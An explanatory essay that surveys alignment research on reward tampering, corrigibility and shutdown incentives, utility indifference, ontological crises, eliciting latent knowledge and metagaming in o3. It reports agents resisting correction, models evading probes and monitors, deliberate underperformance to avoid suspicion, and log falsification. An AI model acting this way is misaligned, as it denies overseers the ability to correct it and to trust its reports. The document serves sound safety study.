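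Hibbard describes an environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point each time it correctly guesses the third. It can also turn on a delusion box, which lets it choose what the two visible variables appear to be. The hidden variable takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can guess correctly every time. That visible variable follows a regular pattern but departs from it at random in 1% of steps. With the box on, the agent would have to extrapolate the pattern and would miss the departures. After a hundred steps, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time, so it leaves the box off.

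This agent needs accurate beliefs to score, and real observations to keep them accurate. If the pattern had no random departures, the agent could learn it once, stop observing it, and lose nothing by using the box. Hibbard proves the result for examples, not for a general class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model, using terms such as "the variable that is not observed" or "John Smith is healthy" that will match something in that model. A separate problem is that the terms might stop matching if the agent's concepts change.

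*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample to the idea that utility functions over states always prevent wireheading. The state of the world includes the agent's own sensors and registers, so a utility function could give its highest value to states in which a delusion fixes the reward at 1. An agent with this function would use an accurate model of the world to delude itself. Its objective would formally be a preference about the world, but it would still be to maximize the reward signal. Hibbard has replied that model-based utility functions are different in spirit. That seems fair, but then preventing wireheading depends on choosing a sensible function as well as on computing it on a model.

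### A reward rule that may change

A utility function that never changes is a problem if it was wrong to begin with. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber considered how to handle a changing function while designing *Gödel machines*, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to score simulated futures with the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for "reward function").

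The agent needs query access to the rule, meaning it can look up the reward the rule would give to an imagined state. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried this in a gridworld where words on the grid spell out the reward rule and the agent can push them around. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard reinforcement learner soon began pushing the words so that rocks earned reward, while a current-RF agent left them alone. The current-RF agent had two value functions, one for rocks in the goal area and one for diamonds, and the words on the grid determined which one it maximised. The standard learner collected more reward, but the current-RF agent was much better at collecting diamonds.

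A current-RF agent chooses each action using the rule in force at that time, so it may undo its own work. If the rule changes from rocks to diamonds halfway through an episode, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent. A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its later actions will follow the later rule. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will follow the present rule until the end, even though it will switch when the rule changes.

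The difference is large in the gridworld where the rule wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user. At the start, θ_rock is +1 and θ_diamond is −1. Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach, and the agent can push both as quickly as one. The shortest route passes the user and leaves 12 steps with something in the goal area. Walking around the user leaves 10 such steps, or 8 if the agent then flips θ_diamond to +1. The last three columns show how each agent values each route.

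| Route | What would actually follow | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | Diamond for 12 steps | 12 | −12 | 12 |
| Around the user | Rock for 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Around the user, flipping θ_diamond | Both for 8 steps | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The standard agent flips the setting and gathers everything. The TI-considering agent has no reason to flip it, because under the present rule the diamond would cancel out the rock. It walks around the user and keeps gathering rocks, because it foresees that it would bring a diamond after the correction, which would lose 12 points under the present rule. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will bring a rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the shortest route. It passes the user, who corrects the rule, and from then on it plans to bring the diamond. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusions about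 all three agents.

The TI-considering agent uses its current rule to judge any change to that rule. This is why it doesn't tamper. It is also why it resists correction by the user, even when the change is an improvement, just as it would resist sabotage by a stranger.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but does nothing to seek it. In this example, it meets the user only because the user is on the shortest route. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks and never meet the user. It also doesn't protect the rule from accidents. The agent in the word-pushing experiment could end up collecting rocks if it pushed the wrong word by accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the rule from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

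These conclusions require the rule to be private, as it usually is in the causal influence diagrams, and to score states of the world without regard to its own later settings. Under these two assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the rule. For a TI-considering agent, the rule must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the rule to learn something from the user's reaction. If all three assumptions hold, the TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for the rule is to preserve it.

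Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, because it values a situation by the best action available there, regardless of what the agent will actually do. Some variants of SARSA may naturally consider those changes, because SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes.

### Scores computed from beliefs

Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent input tampering, because the unaltered rule still rewards a view full of fake diamonds.

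One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's whole history of actions and observations. For example, the rule could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, pushes the diamond to the right and stops. Such a rule exists whenever a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, but a designer who could write it would usually find it easier to program that sequence directly.

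Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into a more practical remedy, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that has added four fake diamonds to its view can remember doing so. If it believes that there is really one diamond in the goal area, it gets 1 point instead of 4. This works only under certain conditions:

- The agent's beliefs must keep track of the real diamonds. A model trained to predict observations has a reason to do this only if the real diamonds might affect what the agent sees later. In the gridworld they might, because trying to add a fifth fake removes the other four and clears the view.
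- The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. If it misreads some of them, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into those belief states.
- The way the agent represents its beliefs must stay the same, or the reward function must change to match. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number as confidence in state 1 would now encourage the opposite behaviour.

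The last condition brings back the problem of time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent may avoid learning to preserve its predictive model, because a new model could change what it later pursues. This is a problem when the agent's reward depends on accurate beliefs. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to avoid learning, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-RF optimisation. Under their assumptions, the agent then has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs, though someone still has to write a good reward function.

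### Keeping correction possible

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. They show why this is hard to achieve with the example of an agent that has a normal goal but also receives some payoff for shutting down if people press a shutdown button. The agent's behavior depends heavily on the size of this payoff.

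Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and that people press the button half the time. For a cost of 1 if it ends up working normally, the agent can lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected values are as follows:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
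| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent tries to stop people from pressing the button if the payoff for shutting down is 0, and tries to make them press it if the payoff is 20, possibly by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as working. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions of both failures. They also reject penalising deception as a remedy, because the agent would then look for ways of influencing people that didn't meet the designers' definition of deception. They compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

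The middle row is an example of *indifference*. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with an AI system and a guard who is ready to blow it up at the first sign of trouble. An ordinary agent would try to get control of the guard or the explosives. An indifferent agent would have no reason to, because it would expect to do equally well whether or not the explosion happened.

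*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends this to agents whose reward function changes. Its example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half of the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look the right age. A human checks 1% of visitors, and the robot loses a point for a mistake.

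The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. It therefore gives everyone a wristband, because the extra drinks add far more points than the occasional penalty removes.

To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar:

corrective reward = (best value still available under the old reward) − (value the agent expects under the new reward).

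The second term cancels whatever the robot gains at the bar by handing out extra wristbands. Only the penalties at the door then matter, and these average 1/200 of a point per visitor if the robot gives everyone a wristband, but 1/300 if it judges by appearance. So it judges by appearance, and later serves whoever has a wristband. In the gridworld, the same correction would compensate the agent for the rocks it gave up by visiting the user. The agent would value the route past the user at 12 instead of −12, and would take it.

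Indifference has several drawbacks. The correction has to be calculated with the world model that the agent actually uses, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this model is true. The corrective reward is also unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing. They suggest making the subtracted term slightly smaller, so that the agent would expect to lose a little by deleting the reward. According to a LessWrong page on *utility indifference*, an early formula for it is also suspect because it subtracts the new utility function, and an agent might gain by doing badly at a subtracted goal.

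Even a perfectly indifferent agent is not fully corrigible. Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell someone about it, but an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to care whether it works. They also want the agent to build only other agents that obey shutdown commands. In 2015 they knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

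*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a newer construction in which the agent can refuse any update without giving up any of the original reward, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent an update some other way. For each action, the agent predicts how much of the original reward it would collect if it took that action and refused updates. It then receives the predicted amount immediately, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent's objective counts only this immediate reward.

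In Hudson's gridworld, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target, but it can detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose that going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and that the detour is worth 8 either way. With a bonus of 0.1, the transformation raises the value of going straight and accepting shutdown to 10.1, more than any other choice. Hudson found that agents trained in the ordinary way resisted correction even in very simple gridworlds, and that the transformation prevented this. Putting the idea in a language model's prompt also greatly reduced how often models disguised their written reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

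The construction works only if every way of blocking updates has some disadvantage for the agent, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid blocking them. It also works only for goals that don't include their own preservation. An agent that always accepts updates never finds out what would have happened if it had refused, so its predictions may be hard to check.

Another approach is to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a reward function that the agent can't influence. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user's corrections goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might interrogate people forcefully to learn more, or ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. In a variant, the agent uses the reward rule that would have been in force if it had followed some harmless policy, such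 as going to the user and staying there. This agent can work out that the user would have chosen diamonds, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

### Written objectives and trained networks

Each of these designs corresponds to one of the four objectives. The standard agent has the signal objective. Hibbard's agent has the outcome objective if its designers specify diamonds in the goal area. Both current-RF agents have the rule objective, judged by the settings at the moment of choice. They differ only in what they do before the rule changes. An agent that uses corrections as evidence of what the user wants has something close to the intention objective, though it assumes that this stays fixed.

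As in the three test cases, an agent with a fixed outcome objective ignores both a tempting switch and users who change their minds. If it expects the users to rewrite its objective, it has a reason to stop them. A TI-ignoring agent lets them rewrite it, but keeps bringing diamonds until they do.

All of this concerns agents whose objective someone has written down. Everitt and colleagues say they address only *outer alignment*, which concerns the objective used in training, not *inner alignment*, which concerns the objective a trained model acquires. Even if the CoinRun agent's designers had replaced its reward with a carefully designed score for predicted states in which the character has the coin, training might still have taught it to run to the right.

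An agent can plan ahead without having one of these safer objectives. PlaNet, for example, scores imagined futures with a reward model trained on the reward signals it has received. If those signals included the results of tampering, the model could learn to predict high reward for tampering, and the agent would then plan to tamper. A current-RF agent avoids this by querying the current reward function directly. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter believe that designers could convert most model-based algorithms into current-RF optimisers fairly easily, but that model-free ones may be harder to convert.

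Training could also produce something similar by accident. Byrnes's planning agents and Turner's trash-collecting robot judge changes to themselves by the values they already have, so they resemble the TI-considering agent and might resist correction as it does. But nobody would have written the objective such a system protects, so it might be an intended one, such as keeping floors clean, or an unintended one, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level.

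## Tying an objective to concepts in a changing world model

An agent that scores predicted states of the world needs some way to tell which of those states contain diamonds. It can identify diamonds only through a representation, such as a pattern of activity in a network. One could object that the agent therefore wants whatever sets off the pattern, rather than diamonds. If so, no desire is purely de re (about the thing itself), and it seems that no agent really has an outcome objective.

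### What puts a thinker in touch with a thing

The same objection applies to people, who also think about things through representations. In 1969 the philosopher David Kaplan accepted this and asked which representations are good enough for a thought to be about a particular thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his test case was the shortest spy. A man named Ralph might reason that there must be a shortest spy, because there are finitely many spies and no two are exactly the same height. Ralph would then believe that the shortest spy is a spy, but the FBI would have no reason to interview Ralph, because he has nobody in particular in mind.

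Kaplan required two things of the name or image through which someone thinks about an object. It must be *of* the object, meaning roughly that the object played the right part in how the thinker acquired the name or image. It must also be vivid, meaning rich enough to matter in the thinker's picture of the world. Brenda, who has watched from her hotel window as Bill enjoyed himself at Disneyland, meets both conditions, while Sally, who has a general belief about whoever is at Disneyland, meets neither. Many philosophers think requirements like these are too strict to fit the way we report beliefs, but Openshaw argues in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* that this conclusion rests on poorly motivated claims about such reports.

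On a view like Kaplan's, an agent can want diamonds de re through a representation, provided diamonds helped produce the representation and the agent plans with it. The distinction between the objectives therefore still holds despite the objection. But an engineer has to find out which of a network's many internal variables stands for diamonds, and whether it stands for the stones or for pictures of them, which is the frog problem again. The variable also has to keep its meaning as the network learns.

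### A corridor with an extra square

A model's *ontology* is the set of things and states that it allows for. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that clearly counts as an atom, so the agent can no longer work out what its goal requires. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

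Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and an agent may manipulate any signal meant to measure it. The signal objective is more stable than the outcome objective in this one respect, because adopting a better theory of physics doesn't change the number in the register.

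De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Suppose the old model has a utility U(i) for each state i. The translation φ gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability φ(i | s) that it corresponds to old state i. The new utility is then an average:

U_new(s) = sum over i of φ(i | s) × U(i).

To find a good φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get the new model's prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of translations with the smallest total.

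In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from ten random starting points gave the translation in the second column below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which values the old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

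| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

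A deeper limitation is that the method uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose the gridworld agent's old model has a single state for "diamond in the goal area", and its new model distinguishes a real diamond from a glass copy that looks and moves the same. Both new states correspond to the old one, so the agent values them equally. Users who want diamonds for cutting tools would disagree, but the method takes no input from them, and the old model doesn't determine which of the two the agent was after.

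### Values that depend on someone else's model

Consulting the users brings in their models of the world, because people's values also depend on what they believe about it. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) treats a person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action with the highest expected utility according to her own model of the world. Her utility depends mostly on *latent variables*, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which she infers from the light she sees and the sound she hears.

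She also wants these things to be as she hopes, not just to believe they are. Suppose an AI system shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country she rarely hears about. She won't rank that world lower if the pictures don't show the genocide. If they do show it, probably in a news broadcast, the system may learn only that she prefers genocides not to be reported in the news.

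The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. But she can't predict all the effects of a complicated action, and her model may be wrong about the effects she does consider. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a medieval farmer's. The system can't fill these gaps by watching her behavior either, because she may care about the happiness of people she will never affect, and none of her choices would reveal that.

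So the system has to find out what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's world model correspond to in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and thinks the pointers are the difficult part of learning human values. For example, the person might value the happiness of ghosts. If the system plans with her model, it will make bad predictions. A better model would contain no ghosts to make happy. Her desire for a particular ghost's happiness can't be de re, since there is no ghost for it to be about.

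Trees are more promising. They form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and someone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to notice this pattern. A matching variable in an AI system makes a pointer possible, but somebody still has to find the variable and make the objective depend on it. In a 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski notes that people use the name for several related problems, and that Wentworth had isolated one of them.

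### Using a value and mentioning it

In 2017 Demski compared a similar difficulty to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. We use the name "Henry" when we say Henry is tall, and we mention it when we say "Henry" has five letters. An agent can likewise use its utility function, by applying it to the diamonds it predicts, or mention it, by trying to get a high output from whatever is labeled "my utility function". Only an agent that mentions the function has a reason to rewrite it.

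Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading, because scoring the future with the current function solves it. The hard problem arises when designers can't write the function down and can only point to it, for instance as "whatever these people value". Since the agent doesn't have the function, it has to look for something that fits the description. People's answers, their approval and the values they would hold after some persuasion may all seem to fit. The designers need a *stable pointer* to value, which keeps picking out the right thing however hard the agent optimizes its surroundings.

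An agent with the intention objective faces the hard problem by definition, because its desire is de dicto, meaning that it wants whatever fits the description "what the users want". If designers gave it a fixed function instead, it would no longer need a pointer, but it would stop adapting when users changed their minds.

Turner replied that both problems come from treating human judgement as a black box and from the mistaken view that a reinforcement learning agent tries to get reward. Turner argued that designers should instead choose rewards that build good values into the network directly. The agent would then use these values, and designers would not have to worry about it maximising a quotation of them. Turner was confident that skilful training on human feedback could do this.

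Demski answered that trainers still need a theory of what they are trying to teach. For example, they might penalise an agent for manipulating its reward circuitry and reward it for leaving the circuitry alone. The agent could still manipulate the people who give the feedback, and trainers might not notice this until they spell out what the agent is supposed to want.

Turner's proposal removes the pointer from the agent but leaves the designers with much the same problem. To make the agent care about diamonds, they need to know whether their rewards have tied its behaviour to its variable for diamonds. The obvious way to check is to ask the network.

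### The reporter that learns to say what people would think

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why asking may not work. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained predictor receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for action sequences whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and might produce a good-looking video by swapping the diamond for a fake or putting a screen in front of the camera.

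The predictor must represent the screen somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and there at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

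- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space. The translator would find the points that hold the diamond and check whether they are on the pedestal.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
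|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing screen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters earn the same score if the training examples come only from the first two rows. The human simulator scores better if some examples come from the third row and people label them wrongly. If designers rely on the human simulator's answers to choose plans, the system gains by fooling people, as it did before.

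People could learn more, perhaps with AI help, so that they can label harder cases. But a network may acquire knowledge much more easily than people can come to understand it. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts how a protein folds may be far easier to train than one that can also explain why. People could also try to adopt the network's whole model, but in the worst case that model has no variable for "diamond". People would then face an ontological crisis of their own. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the network's model to people's *ontology identification*.

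Designers might also penalise complexity, which could count against the human simulator because it needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may grow with the predictor while the human simulator stays the same size. For example, people might have to be defined in terms of solid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. A penalty for computing time works better, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, but it fails if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer quickly.

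The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another suggestion, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could pass this test by using that state as a random seed. It would pick, more or less at random, one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and describe it.

These arguments concern the worst case and don't establish which reporter ordinary training would produce. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress or understood why the problem was hard, but researchers still treated it as open in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with the causal influence diagrams that Everitt, a co-author, had used to study tampering. It defines honesty as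 accurately reporting one's beliefs. An agent might instead learn to give the answers that people would evaluate as true, which the paper describes as a natural but undesirable way to generalise from training.

### Looking for the variable in trained networks

Researchers can also skip the reporter and search a network's activity directly, usually with a *linear probe*. At some layer of the network, each input produces a list of numbers h. The probe multiplies these by weights w, adds the products, and predicts "true" if the total w·h is above a threshold. Researchers fit w on examples where they know the answer.

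In 2023 Mallen and colleagues tested probes on language models they had trained to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers could often recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) built models that use a secret, such as a hidden word or the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked directly.

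A probe's success may mean less than it seems to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gave a model a description of an ant's moves on a grid and a possible final position, then compared a probe with the model's own leaning towards judging the position right or wrong. The wrong positions were correct answers to other questions, so the position alone offered no clue, and guessing would score 0.5. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's leaning 0.59, so the model held some information that its verdicts didn't fully express. On paths too long for the model to track, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the researchers concluded that it had no hidden knowledge to find.

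The same researchers examined the more common kind of experiment, in which the model writes out an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. A simple predictor using ten visible features of the text matched or outperformed the probes. This casts doubt on many earlier claims that models encode more information than their output shows.

It's a further step to use a probe as a training target. If a learning algorithm rewards a high value of w·h, it can raise that value by changing what the network does, or by changing how the network represents what it does. The second result would be much like tampering with the inputs to a reward rule, though the network need not intend it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews the evidence, which points both ways:

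- Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced flattery in language models by penalising them according to a probe.
- Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with a lie detector. Depending on the details of training, the models became honest or learned to evade the detector.
- Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models can learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that some more complex probes resisted.

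Using several probes, or refitting them as the network changes, may help. Refitting makes sense given de Blanc's problem, because a fixed w is reliable only if the network keeps representing things the same way during training. But someone has to supply correct examples for every refit, which is hardest in cases people can't judge. These experiments also concern flattery, lies and insults, which people can usually recognise, so they provide little evidence about a diamond behind a convincing screen.

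*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under many levels of oversight and tells it which level applies, in the hope that it will later respond well when told that an ideal evaluator is watching. The model might extrapolate from poor evaluators to one who knows everything the model knows, or only to a more careful person who would still believe what the screen shows.

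To test such methods, researchers need models that hide what they know. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to find security flaws in software and to withhold them when the overseer appears not to know the answer. The strongest of these models resisted attempts to extract the flaws much better than earlier test models did, and it could still find them. Finke knows what the model is hiding, so researchers can check whether a method works. If a method found nothing in a model that nobody had trained to hide anything, they couldn't tell whether the method was too weak or there was nothing to find.

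### Can training attach an agent to diamonds?

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how ordinary training might make an agent want diamonds without anyone defining a diamond or pointing to one. The story counts as a success if the agent makes lots of diamonds, even if it kills everyone, because its purpose is to show that training could instil a chosen value at all. Turner made up many of the details and expected some to be wrong. It goes roughly like this:

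1. A network learns to predict images and text and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. It now has a concept of diamonds, but no rewards yet.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. The concept of a diamond separates the good cases from the bad ones, so the updates connect it to the network's decisions.
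3. Trainers place diamonds at the end of mazes and chess games. The agent learns to plan, and its plans serve the attachment that it already has.
4. The agent comes to understand its own training. By then it wants diamonds, so it avoids updates that would make it want something else.

The trainers don't have to specify how pure a diamond must be. Typical diamonds activate the concept most strongly, and the agent steers towards those.

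Wentworth agreed with most of this but objected to the second step, which assumes that the trainers label every case correctly. If they make mistakes, the agent may learn the labelling process instead, because a thought about what the trainers will reward fits the labels even where the thought about diamonds doesn't. Quintin Pope replied that networks are bad at inferring such hidden causes, and that even neuroscientists don't usually pursue the activity of their own reward circuits. Wentworth answered that the agent needs to pick up only some simple pattern in the mistakes, as the robot claw did when it hovered between the camera and the ball.

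Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much a few labeling mistakes matter. Turner expected slightly worse labels to produce a slightly weaker attachment to diamonds. Wentworth expected the thought that best fits the labels to gain weight exponentially. If each systematic mistake doubled that thought's advantage over its rival, ten mistakes in a thousand labels would make the thought about a thousand times as strong as the rival. Wentworth later said the exact rate was neither obvious nor essential to the argument.

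The policy-gradient formula gives a different answer from both. In the earlier case of the glass bead, a thought about diamonds competes with a thought about the rule. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 trials in the second step. If the two thoughts start equally likely, the thought about the rule reaches a probability of about 65% after 50 trials and 98% after 1,000. But if it starts at 1%, it reaches only about 2% after 1,000 trials, because the algorithm has few chances to strengthen a thought that rarely occurs.

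In this simple learner, the outcome depends on which concepts the network already tends to use when the rewards begin. Turner is more likely to be right if the network has a concept of diamonds but has never encountered the labelling, and Wentworth if it was trained on a lot of text about human raters and their habits, as today's language models are. Wentworth also pointed out that a concept of diamonds isn't enough, because the network has to combine it with others to represent "approach diamonds" or "make diamonds". Such a combination may be no simpler than a common mistake in the labels.

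This account also depends on the early attachment lasting. One commenter doubted that it would last in very large networks, where each update is small and the order of the training examples may make little difference. The network might keep strengthening every thought that fits the rewards, including those it acquires late. The commenter also found it too good to be true that training would depart from ideal reasoning in just the ways designers need. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true doesn't make the idea false, and that people's values seem to benefit from similar departures.

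Even with perfect labels, the agent may not want exactly what the trainers intended. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares expects the agent to end up with a collection of goals about glittering things, stylishly cut stones and being close to diamonds. Turner thinks these would exist alongside a concern for diamonds. Wentworth adds that rewards for approaching diamonds give an agent no reason to create new ones, and suggests rewarding it for the total amount of diamond instead. The fourth step protects whatever mixture of goals results, so an agent that had come to value cut glass would defend that goal too.

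Turner lists as an open question what happens when an agent's view of itself suddenly changes. An agent may first think it is a robot and later learn that it runs on a server farm. If it values being near diamonds, this discovery creates an ontological crisis about a desire de se (a desire about itself), and nothing in its training determines whether "near" now means near the robot or near the servers.

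## Tests of whether language models follow the grader

Turner and Wentworth disagreed about whether a network would come to want diamonds or whatever its trainers' labels rewarded. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied a similar question in language models. They tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when it believes its users or developers want something else.

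### Why good behaviour and stated reasons are not enough

As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, ordinary behaviour can't reveal whether a model follows the grader or the developers' intentions. The usual way to expose a wrong aim is to try new examples. One image classifier seemed to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took each picture, a mistake that pictures from other hospitals can reveal. New examples help much less with a model that follows its grader, because every training example comes with a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts its grader well will score highly on the new examples too, so training on them won't correct its aim. Tests of good behaviour have the same weakness, since somebody or something has to grade them.

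Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes openly discusses how their work will be checked. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos once obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to provoke such behaviour on two checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. Models also sometimes write at length about what the grader would reward and then do something else.

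### Metagaming

Written reasoning can still show when thoughts about grading appear during training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI counted them in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in front of it, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or which keywords a scoring program looks for. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's next move. A model's reasoning can count as metagaming even if it is wrong about the feedback or oversight, or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

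The study followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such remarks stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In Log Falsification, a test where the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

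In one question-and-answer test, though, the model's reasoning depended on the incentives. When the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on. This did not happen when they told it that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and the researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts by hand.

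Metagaming isn't an objective. A model may work out what its grader wants and then ignore it, and in one test that the researchers examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions ended up near where it began even as the model thought more about oversight. Safety training had mixed effects, as a comparison of the last capability checkpoint with the released o3 shows:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
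|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement in Log Falsification is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to keep its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. The researchers were still working on how to distinguish the two.

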